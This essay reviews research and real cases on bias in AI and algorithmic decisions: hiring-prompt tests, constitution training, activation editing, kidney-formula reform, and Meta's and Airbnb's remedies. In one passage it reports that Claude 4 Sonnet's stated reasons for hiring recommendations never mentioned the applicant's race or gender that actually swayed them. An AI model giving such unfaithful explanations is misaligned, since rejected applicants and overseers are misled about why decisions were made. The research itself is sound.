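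Without any special instruction, Claude 2.0 favoured women, non-binary people and people who were not white, and disadvantaged people over 60. The racial preferences were much smaller when the model had to infer race from a name. Tamkin and colleagues then tried various instructions, including one stating that the law forbids considering protected characteristics and another asking for the decision the model would make if it had seen a profile without them. With either of these, the average score across seven traits was about 0.15, enough to turn a 50% chance into 54%.

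An instruction could also remove discrimination by making the model useless, for example by making it answer "no" for everybody. The researchers checked for this and found a correlation of about 0.92 between the answers with and without the two instructions. This suggests that the model still favored mostly the same applicants, but it doesn't rule out a general change in strictness, because lowering everyone's score equally would leave the correlation at 1.

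Tamkin and colleagues offered the instructions as a "dial" that companies, governments and others could use to control a model's preference for disadvantaged groups, but did not say whether anyone should correct that preference. They warned that good results on their questions were not enough reason to use a model for such decisions.

### A public constitution and a company's constitution

Testing a principle used in training is more expensive, because researchers have to train at least two models that differ only in their principles. For *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) trained one model on the constitution Anthropic was then using for Claude and another on principles proposed by 1,002 American adults. Both models had the same training data, settings and number of training steps.

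The participants suggested rules for a chatbot and voted on each other's suggestions. The researchers divided them into two opinion groups by their votes, then scored each rule by multiplying the share of one group that agreed with it by the share of the other. Suppose one group contained 70% of the participants, and 95% of that group agreed with a rule but only 30% of the other group did. About 76% of all participants would agree with the rule, but its score would be 0.95 × 0.30, or 0.29, which is below the cut-off of about 0.72.

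*Alignment as Jurisprudence* objects that the process is still a kind of majority rule. The scoring protects a large enough minority from principles it dislikes, but it can't add a principle that only the minority wants. The opinion groups don't necessarily match ethnic groups, and the survey company's tools did not let the researchers balance the sample by race.

The two constitutions shared about half their ideas. The public one put more emphasis on impartiality and on making answers accessible to disabled people. One principle in the version Anthropic published calls for respecting rights to "universal equality, fair treatment, and protection against discrimination".

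Huang and colleagues compared the models on BBQ, a set of questions that test for stereotypes. A question might describe two job applicants, one of whom uses a wheelchair, and ask which was unqualified. The text gives no evidence either way, so the right answer is that it's impossible to tell. The model trained on the public constitution was less biased on all nine social dimensions tested, with a comparatively large improvement on disability. It did about as well as the other model on general knowledge (72.3% against 72.4%) and school mathematics (85.6% against 85.2%).

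This is good evidence that the wording of a constitution can affect bias, although with only one model per constitution, some of the difference could be chance. It doesn't show which principle was responsible. It also doesn't show what happens without a fairness principle, because Anthropic's list discouraged discrimination too. The model trained on public principles also refused more often to give opinions on political questions. If it was generally more likely to decline, that would have improved its results on BBQ, where declining to choose is often correct. Such an improvement might not carry over to shortlisting job applicants, where an employer has to choose somebody.

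### Realistic hiring prompts

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) examined whether anti-bias instructions still work when a request looks more like one from a real employer. Karvonen and Marks gave models CVs with names that suggested Black or white and male or female applicants. They tried four instructions, ranging from a short legal reminder to a detailed set of fairness principles, and averaged the results. They then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its public careers page.

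| Prompt, always with an anti-bias instruction | Models | Racial gap in interview rates |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | Four open models | Under 2 percentage points |
| With company details | Mistral Small 24B, an open model | 11 points |
| With details about Meta, answer "yes" or "no" | GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 to 9 points |
| With details about Meta, reasons before the answer | The same three | No measurable gap |
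| As above, but accept only the top 10% | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash | The gap returned |

(The researchers used an older Claude model for the last test because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected almost everyone.)

Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black applicants over white ones and women over men. Meta's careers page includes passages praising diversity, but gaps of similar size remained after Karvonen and Marks removed them. An 11-point gap could matter legally. If a model recommended interviewing 50% of applicants with Black-associated names and 39% of those with white-associated names, the impact ratio for white applicants would be 0.78, just below the four-fifths threshold.

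Employers may not be able to catch such bias by reading the model's reasons. Karvonen and Marks looked at 63 CVs for which Claude 4 Sonnet's recommendation changed with the applicant's apparent race or gender, and the stated reasoning never mentioned either. This is a problem for laws like Colorado's, which rely on giving rejected people an explanation, because an applicant could receive a plausible account of her weak points even though a different name would have got her an interview.

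### Editing the model's internal activity

Karvonen and Marks also tried to neutralise information about race and gender inside the model, so that its answers depended less on an instruction to ignore them. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers, known as activations. Leaving out a scaling step, the method works like this for race:

1. Average the activations for texts about Black people and for otherwise similar texts about white people. The difference between the two averages gives a direction, *u*, associated with race.
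2. Find where each average lies along that direction, and call the midpoint *b*.
3. When a new CV arrives, shift its activations, *v*, along the direction until they reach the midpoint.

The formula for the third step is:

v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b)u

Here ⟨v, u⟩ is the position of *v* along the direction *u*, which has length 1. If the two averages lie at 2 and 4, the midpoint is 3. CVs at 4.5 and 1.8 would both move to 3, and their activations in unrelated directions would stay the same.

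With this edit, the gaps in the four open models were typically under one percentage point and always under 2.5, even with realistic prompts. The edit also worked when the CVs had no names but listed an alumni group from a historically Black institution (Howard or Morehouse) or a predominantly white one (Georgetown or Emory). On a test of general knowledge, accuracy fell by 0.1 points for Mistral Small 24B and by 3.7 points for one version of Google's Gemma 3.

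The edit was much more reliable than the instructions, but an employer that rents a closed model can't make that edit, because only the developer has access to the activations. The experiments covered only two racial categories and two genders, and most of the prompts lacked a detailed job description.

### Tests from 2026

More recent tests still find that models treat groups differently. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested 14 models for racial bias, from GPT-3.5 to the leading models of mid-2026, using 24,024 pairs of applications per model. They report that the direction of bias reversed between model generations. Models that favoured Black-associated names also tended to favour female names. Only one model favoured white-associated names, so the evidence for a reversal on race depends heavily on that model. The other models' preferences fit what Karvonen and Marks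 found.

Results from other studies vary more. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) cites a large experiment in which several models gave higher scores to female names but lower scores to Black men's names. It also cites two studies from India. In one, models shortlisted applicants with dominant-caste names more often, while the other swapped names in interview transcripts and found no significant effect. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), a study of hiring in Japan, finds that a preference for women is common in earlier research. But it also describes a study in which ChatGPT's assessments reproduced the gendered language of job advertisements in male-dominated fields. An employer therefore can't assume that a result from another employer's advertisement will apply to its own.

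Some of the measured bias may come from how researchers set up their tests. *Can AI Judge You?* cites a 2026 audit of hiring, lending and medical triage by Vohra and Ravikiran, in which ties and the order of the options affected the results about as much as demographic traits did. Suppose a model compares two equally urgent patients and picks the one listed first 60% of the time. If the researcher always lists the woman first, the model will appear to favour women by 20 points. Always listing the man first would reverse the result. Now suppose a model rates 80 of 100 pairs as equal, prefers the woman in 12 and prefers the man in eight. The gap is four points, but it grows to 20 if the researcher discards the ties.

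### What OpenAI and Anthropic publish

OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how the company wants its models to behave. The latest version, introduced on 29 October 2026 in OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, has five underlying values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Fairness, justice and solidarity are not among them. Care probably comes closest, since it includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

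These values can conflict when an employer uses a model to assess applicants. The employer instructs the model, within limits set by OpenAI, while applicants are affected by the result but give no instructions. If the employer asks for people who will "fit in" with an all-male team, following its intent faithfully could disadvantage women, whereas care would be a reason to question the request. The five values alone do not determine which should take priority, or how large a gap between men and women would be acceptable.

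The change of headings in OpenAI's Model Spec may not mean much in practice. An earlier version had a rule called "Uphold fairness" (Mowshowitz, *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*). The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new version with the old in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and judged them philosophically and practically similar.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes the values and behaviour the company intends Claude to have. In one passage about fairness, quoted in learntechmaury's *Two Surprising Things About Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic says it wants people "across the political spectrum" to see Claude, rightly, as fair and trustworthy. Political even-handedness differs from fairness between job applicants, because a model could describe every party's views accurately and still rank the same CV lower under a woman's name.

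Anthropic admits that Claude's behaviour "might not always reflect the constitution's ideals". OpenAI has said that its current models do not yet fully reflect the October Spec, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters. When OpenAI tested how well earlier models followed the Spec, overall compliance was 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Readers can learn little about group fairness from these averages. If 5% of the test questions concerned it, a model could fail all of them and still score 95%.

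### When identical treatment is the mistake

In the hiring tests, any difference between groups counts as a fault. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, argue that it is sometimes wrong to treat groups identically. Difference awareness means recognising when a distinction between groups matters. For example, the compulsory US military draft applies to men and not to women, so a model that gave both the same answer about it would misinform one group. Wang and colleagues also suggest that calling a Muslim person a terrorist may be more harmful than calling a girl one.

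Wang and colleagues distinguish three kinds of test: those based on facts, those based on values, and those based on associations between groups and other things. The kind of test affects how to fix a wrong answer. Anyone can check an answer about the military draft against the law, but people may reasonably disagree about how much worse one insult is than another, so a developer has to take a position on the insults. They wrote 16,000 questions covering eight scenarios and tested ten models. They found that difference awareness is a separate dimension of fairness, and that existing ways of reducing bias may backfire.

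An instruction to ignore sex might remove a bias from CV screening but also produce a wrong answer about who is subject to a military draft. Editing gender out of a model's activations could do more harm in medicine, where a patient's sex can affect which diagnosis is likely. A test containing only cases where groups should be treated alike would not reveal these errors, because a model that ignored every difference between groups would get full marks.

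Defenders of equal treatment can accept much of this. They want like cases treated alike, and a man and a woman are not like cases under a law that drafts only men. They are more likely to object when a distinction rests on contested values. Someone who cares about people's standing in society, as Anderson does, has a reason to treat the two insults differently, because one reinforces a stereotype that already lowers a group's standing.

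Difference awareness does not justify the preferences that Karvonen and Marks found. No employer chose them, though someone who thinks employers owe Black applicants redress might welcome a gap in those applicants' favour. The gap appeared or disappeared depending on details such as whether the prompt described a company and whether the model gave reasons first. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that a similar preference in Claude 2.0 might have come from the views of the people who rated its answers, or from training against racism and sexism that generalised too far. An employer that wants to favour a group should do so deliberately and check that the law allows it.

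### From test questions to applicants and patients

Tests that change only a name can detect direct discrimination but not most disparate impact. A model that marks down every CV with a career break, a proxy for sex, will pass because it treats the same CV identically under a man's name and a woman's. Finding the effect on women requires comparing results for real applicants, as New York's bias audits try to do.

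Most of these tests also have no correct answers to compare the model's decisions with. Tamkin and colleagues used hypothetical decisions, so nobody could check whether the model approved loans for people who would have repaid them or ordered tests for patients who were ill. A model could recommend a scan for 30% of men and 30% of women and still miss far more illness among women.

People then decide what to do with a model's answer. Suppose a model recommends interviewing Black applicants 11 percentage points more often than white applicants with the same CV. If recruiters follow it in 80% of cases and ignore race in the rest, the gap in interviews is about nine points. If they instead favour white applicants by ten points in those other cases, the gap falls to about seven. Recruiters who favour white applicants and overrule the model in most cases could reverse the gap.

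A bad test result is therefore more informative than a good one. If a model shows a gap between groups with an employer's actual prompt and job description, the employer has good reason to change something before using it. The employer learns little from a simple test that shows no gap, because Karvonen and Marks produced gaps in models that had passed such tests just by adding text from a careers page. The employer could learn more by running paired CVs through its whole hiring process, including the recruiters' decisions, and repeating this whenever the model or prompt changes. A hospital would also have to follow real patients to see whether those with the same illness received the right treatment equally often.

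## Where did outcomes measurably improve, and what caused it?

Following real patients or applicants is expensive, and few organisations do it. But in four American cases, researchers measured unequal treatment before and after somebody tried to correct it, and in a fifth, Airbnb took the measurements itself. Such comparisons can mislead if the correction exists only in a simulation, so that nobody has yet been treated differently, or if the gap shrank on a measure that matters little to the people it describes.

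### A health-care algorithm trained on costs

American health systems give some patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Because this help is expensive, many systems use software to choose who gets it. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used product at a large academic hospital, using records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. The hospital automatically identified patients for its programme if the software's risk score put them in the top 3%, and asked doctors to consider anyone in the top 45%.

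At the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients 3.8, so Black patients had to be sicker to be selected. The developers had trained the model to predict medical costs, which it did about equally well for both groups. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, the health system spent $1,801 a year less on Black patients, so the scores badly understated how sick they were. The health system may have spent less on them because they faced more barriers to care or trusted doctors less.

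The researchers estimated how the top 3% would change under other methods.

| How the top 3% is chosen | Share who are Black |
|---|---|
| The product as sold | 17.7% |
| Simulation that swaps healthier white patients for sicker Black ones until both groups are equally ill at the cut-off | 46.5% |
| New model predicting total costs | 14.1% |
| New model predicting the costs of emergencies and hospital stays | 21.0% |
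| New model predicting active chronic conditions | 26.7% |

The 46.5% figure comes from a simulation that used each patient's race and actual later health. Real software can't know a patient's later health, and the new models used neither piece of information, so their results are a better guide to what a hospital could achieve. Changing the target raised the Black share from 14.1% in the first of these models to 26.7% in the last.

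Doctors corrected very little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, and would have made up 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores.

When the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. A test version that predicted a mixture of health and cost reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. Because the rest of the model stayed the same, this is strong evidence that the bias came from what the model was built to predict. Outside measurement led the manufacturer to join the work voluntarily, but the paper reports only a goal of including the improvement in a future version. The study therefore can't show whether any patients received more help or became healthier.

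### Face analysis after a public audit

The 2018 Gender Shades audit tested commercial products that classify people as male or female from a photograph. It named the companies that made them, IBM, Microsoft and Face++, and all three released updates within seven months. Raji and Buolamwini (2019) retested the products in *Actionable Auditing* and found that error rates for darker-skinned women, the group with the largest improvement, had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points.

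For comparison, the follow-up audit tested Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named. Amazon's product misclassified 31.37% of darker-skinned women and Kairos's misclassified 22.50%, much higher error rates than those of the companies that had received bad publicity. A shortage of money or engineers can hardly explain Amazon's result.

The comparison is limited, however, because the first audit did not cover Amazon or Kairos. They could also have improved substantially without being named, but there are no earlier figures to check. The named companies may also have prepared for a test they expected to face again. Publicity is still the most likely cause, given how quickly all three named companies responded.

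It is much less clear that darker-skinned women were better off. Whether a woman gains when software classifies her face correctly depends on who is using it. Accurate software might save her from an embarrassing mistake at a shop's entrance, or help the shop profile her.

### Removing race from the kidney formula

The third case involves a formula far simpler than AI, but it has the best evidence that people benefited. Doctors estimate how well kidneys filter blood from the level of creatinine, a waste product. For decades, the standard formulas gave Black patients a higher estimate than other patients with the same creatinine level, age and sex. One formula multiplied their results by 1.159 and another by 1.210, according to HCPLive's *How Rewriting Race-Based GFR Equations Changed Kidney Transplant Access*. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney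 test* (2026) traces the adjustment to studies with few Black patients and a false theory about creatinine.

The multiplier mattered because American patients can start to build up waiting time for a transplant once their estimate falls to 20. If a Black woman's result was 18, the multiplier of 1.159 raised it to 20.9, so her waiting time did not start.

In 2021, a joint task force of the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology recommended a formula for estimating kidney function that leaves out race. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the rules for American transplants, then banned race-based formulas from July 2022. *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease* notes that the ban did not help Black patients already on the waiting list, because it left their starting dates unchanged. A second rule, described in OPTN's *Modify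 Waiting Time for Candidates Affected by Race-Inclusive Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate*, took effect on 5 January 2023. It required every kidney transplant programme to find the Black candidates who should have qualified sooner and apply to have their waiting time backdated.

A 2026 study by Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues examined 181,314 candidates, 31% of them Black. Of these candidates, 21,119 got waiting time back, with a median gain of 1.7 years. The researchers tested whether the trend in transplants changed suddenly when the policy began. HCPLive reports that transplants among Black candidates rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings (95% confidence interval 3.5 to 7.0). Transplants among other candidates did not change significantly. A cause that affected everybody, such as a general increase in donated kidneys, should have raised transplants in both groups.

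Other candidates are an imperfect control group because they compete for the same kidneys. If the number of kidneys had been fixed, a gain of 5.3 per 1,000 for Black candidates would have meant a loss of about 2.4 per 1,000 for the others, who are more than twice as numerous. The confidence interval for the others runs from a fall of 1.8 to a rise of 0.7, so they may have lost a little, but probably less than 2.4. The overall transplant rate rose during the study.

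The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that 7,484 of the candidates who got time back received a kidney by June 2025. The policy did not cause all of those transplants, since many of these people would have reached the top of the list anyway.

After the initial rise, the transplant rate among Black candidates fell slowly, at the same pace as everyone else's. In HCPLive's *OPTN Policy Gave Back Time, Increased Transplants for Black Kidney Candidates*, Pranav Garimella of the American Kidney Fund says the rise did not continue because the policy repaid a "historical debt", which could happen only once. Getting onto the list remains difficult. The formula also accounts for only part of the wider gap. *Identifying when racial and ethnic disparities arise*, a study of almost 100,000 listed candidates, found that 75.9% of white candidates but only 58.1% of Black candidates received a transplant within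 five years.

Professional advice and a compulsory rule both contributed, since the task force supplied the new formula and OPTN required every programme to use it. OPTN's rules came so close together that something other than the backdating could have caused some of the rise, but the timing and the comparison group make the backdating the most plausible cause. KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) reports that a growing number of specialties and hospitals are giving up tools that take race into account, though changing a formula in another field may not bring a similar benefit.

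### Compensating people already harmed

Better prediction protects future patients but doesn't undo past harm. If the health-care algorithm's manufacturer had released the corrected version, sicker Black patients would have entered the programme from then on, but those the old version excluded would still have missed years of help. The kidney policy is unusual because it tried to make up for what people had lost. If the woman with a result of 18 had to wait another two years for her official estimate to reach 20, the new formula alone would leave her two years behind. Backdating restores those years of priority, though not any health she lost in the meantime.

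Defenders of equal treatment can support this policy even though only Black candidates qualify, because it corrects errors in individual records. According to a presentation by SRTR, the registry that analyses American transplant data, a programme must document that a candidate's estimate was above 20 with the race-based formula and would have been 20 or below without it. A lender that gave group B extra loans to make up for past exclusion would find it much harder to correct for individual losses, because it could seldom tell which applicants had lost out or by how much.

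Requiring proof also excludes people. Fewer than one in three Black candidates got any waiting time back. Some of the rest had never been tested before their kidneys failed, so the formula may not have delayed them, but others had lost their records or attended centres with few staff to search for the records. Of the 274 eligible Black patients at the hospital in *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation*, 109 got time back, 104 lacked the necessary laboratory results and nine had died.

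Backdating didn't require finding anyone to blame. People it missed might try to establish blame in court, but that is slower. In a proposed class action, patients accuse the United Network for Organ Sharing, the non-profit organisation that has long run the transplant network, of prolonging their waits by encouraging hospitals to use the race-based adjustment. The organisation is asking to be removed from the case, arguing that its policy was "silent" on how to calculate the scores, according to Law360's *Organ Network Says Kidney Race Bias Claims Can't Proceed*.

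### Meta's housing adverts

In June 2022 Meta settled a US Justice Department lawsuit accusing it of discrimination in housing adverts on Facebook. Meta denied wrongdoing but agreed to pay $115,054, the highest penalty the law allowed (Reuters, 2022). It also agreed to change the algorithms that deliver adverts. An advertiser can target everyone in a city, but these algorithms choose who sees the advert, partly by predicting who will click.

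Meta's remedy, the Variance Reduction System, compares each group's share of an advert's eligible audience with its share of impressions (the times the advert appears on a screen). The variance is half the sum of the differences. If men and women each make up 50% of the eligible audience, but men receive 40% of the impressions and women 60%, the variance is ½ × (10 + 10), or 10%. To reduce the variance, the system raises or lowers the advertiser's bids in the auctions that decide which advert each user sees.

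The settlement required racial variance of 10% or less for at least 80.1% of housing adverts with 300 or more impressions. Guidehouse, the consultancy that Meta paid to check compliance, calculated that 81.3% of these adverts were within the limit, but it worked from aggregated data that Meta had supplied.

Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, tested the system without relying on Meta's figures. They bought pairs of identical adverts and labelled one of each pair as housing, which activates the system. They used adverts for hair products, golf, universities and financial services, because real housing adverts must carry the label. In the 18 pairs that tested race, variance was always above 10% without the system and below 10% with it. The unlabelled advert in each pair works as a control, so this is the strongest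 evidence in the five cases that an intervention shrank a gap. The control is imperfect because the two versions were sent to separate audiences so that they wouldn't bid against each other.

Users did not necessarily benefit, and nobody measured whether more Black families found homes. Across all 36 pairs, Meta's system lowered the number of people an advert reached by 9.8% on average and raised the cost of reaching each person by 12%. In four of six tests with the hair-product advert, both of the groups compared saw it less, which is levelling down. When Imana and colleagues instead split an advert's budget, it reached more people in every group than it did with Meta's system, and at a lower cost, so the loss was avoidable.

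The targets have weaknesses too. They count impressions instead of people, so showing an advert once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as perfect equality. They also give a small advert the same weight as a large one. In a sample of political adverts, the largest 19% received 79% of the impressions, so Meta could meet the target for race while leaving most impressions uncorrected. The researchers showed that the terms permit this, but they did not show that Meta did it.

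Meta later voluntarily extended the system to job and credit adverts, which lets us compare a legal duty with a promise at the same company. Imana and colleagues ran the hair-product advert under different labels. They estimated that Black users made up 42% of the eligible audience.

| Label on the advert | Share of the audience who were Black |
|---|---|
| None | 60–65% |
| Jobs or credit (voluntary) | 55–60% |
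| Housing (legal duty) | 43–44% |

With the voluntary labels, variance stayed above 10%, close to the result with no system. The test used one advert and three audiences, so it can't establish how the system treats job adverts in general. But it suggests that the binding targets caused most of the improvement, since Meta already had the technology. The Justice Department announced court oversight only until 27 June 2026. The tests by Imana and colleagues took place before that date, so they can't show whether Meta has kept the gap small without court oversight.

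### Did a voluntary commitment work at Airbnb?

Airbnb looks like the best example of a company improving results without an order from a court or regulator. It requires users to agree not to discriminate, and in 2020 it launched Project Lighthouse to measure how often guests of different races manage to book. Airbnb uses first names and photographs to estimate how hosts would perceive a guest's race. Hosts, not an AI system, make most of the decisions here, but the company controls the process they use to make them.

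Fortune (2022) reported the 2021 results, from a random sample of 750,000 requests, and Skift later reported the 2023 results. The last three rows below are calculated from the published rates.

| | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Black guests' success rate | 91.4% | 94.8% |
| White guests' success rate | 94.1% | 96.2% |
| Gap in percentage points | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| Black guests' failure rate | 8.6% | 5.2% |
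| White guests' failure rate | 5.9% | 3.8% |
| Black failure rate ÷ white failure rate | 1.46 | 1.37 |

The gap in success rates between Black and white guests fell by about half, and both groups' rates rose. But Black guests' requests were still 1.37 times as likely to fail as white guests', a ratio only slightly lower than before. About three-quarters of the narrowing would have happened even if failures had fallen by the same proportion for both groups.

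Some of the changes that Airbnb credits for the improvement help all guests. According to its *2024 update*, the company made pending requests more prominent, so hosts left fewer of them unanswered. Black guests gain most in percentage points because more of their requests were failing. Airbnb also made it easier for guests to collect reviews, which improve their chances of being accepted. A measure aimed directly at bias had less effect. Since 2018, hosts have seen a guest's photograph only after accepting the booking, and Airbnb found that this reduced the gap only slightly.

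Airbnb's measure reflects the effect on people's lives more directly than Meta's, because a successful booking gives a traveller somewhere to stay. The evidence about what caused the improvement is much weaker. Airbnb (2025) says it came "thanks in part" to the company's own changes, but there was no control group, and travel in 2021 was still recovering from the pandemic. If hosts had more empty rooms in 2023, they might have accepted more guests of every race without any new policy. The figures also come from Airbnb itself and leave out people who stopped using the site because they expected to be refused.

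Airbnb also did more than make a commitment. Skift (2022) dates its civil rights audit to 2016 and notes that the company launched Project Lighthouse with Color of Change, a racial justice organisation. The Airbnb case therefore shows at most that a voluntary principle can accompany improvement when a company also measures results, publishes them and changes its product. It doesn't show that the principle caused the improvement or those actions.

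### What separated these cases from the failures

In all five cases, measurement was necessary to know that a gap had narrowed, but measurement alone isn't enough to make outcomes fairer. Amsterdam carefully measured its welfare model's bias and still went back to using caseworkers, and New York's published hiring audits have not been shown to make hiring fairer.

It is more useful to compare the cases by who could act on the result. IBM could retrain one product and improve it for every customer. OPTN could issue one rule for every kidney transplant programme, and Meta could adjust every housing advert through one system. But in New York, thousands of employers make their own decisions, and the law does not require them to close any gap they find. Requirements also work better when they specify the result. The kidney rule specified whose records programmes had to correct and how, which is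 much easier to check than a duty to be fair. But a specific target can be badly chosen, as Meta's focus on impressions shows.

Published principles may have helped at an earlier stage, for instance by persuading researchers to look for bias or doctors to take it seriously. The evidence from these cases can't confirm or rule that out, but it does show more immediate causes, such as an audit that named companies or a rule that hospitals had to follow.

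All five cases also come from reports of progress, so we can't use them to estimate how often audits or rules succeed. Other companies may have received equally damaging audits and changed nothing. A software company could test a correction by releasing it to a random half of its hospital customers and comparing how many sick patients in each group got help before releasing it to the rest. The same experiment with the kidney policy would have made some patients wait longer to be credited with time they were already owed.
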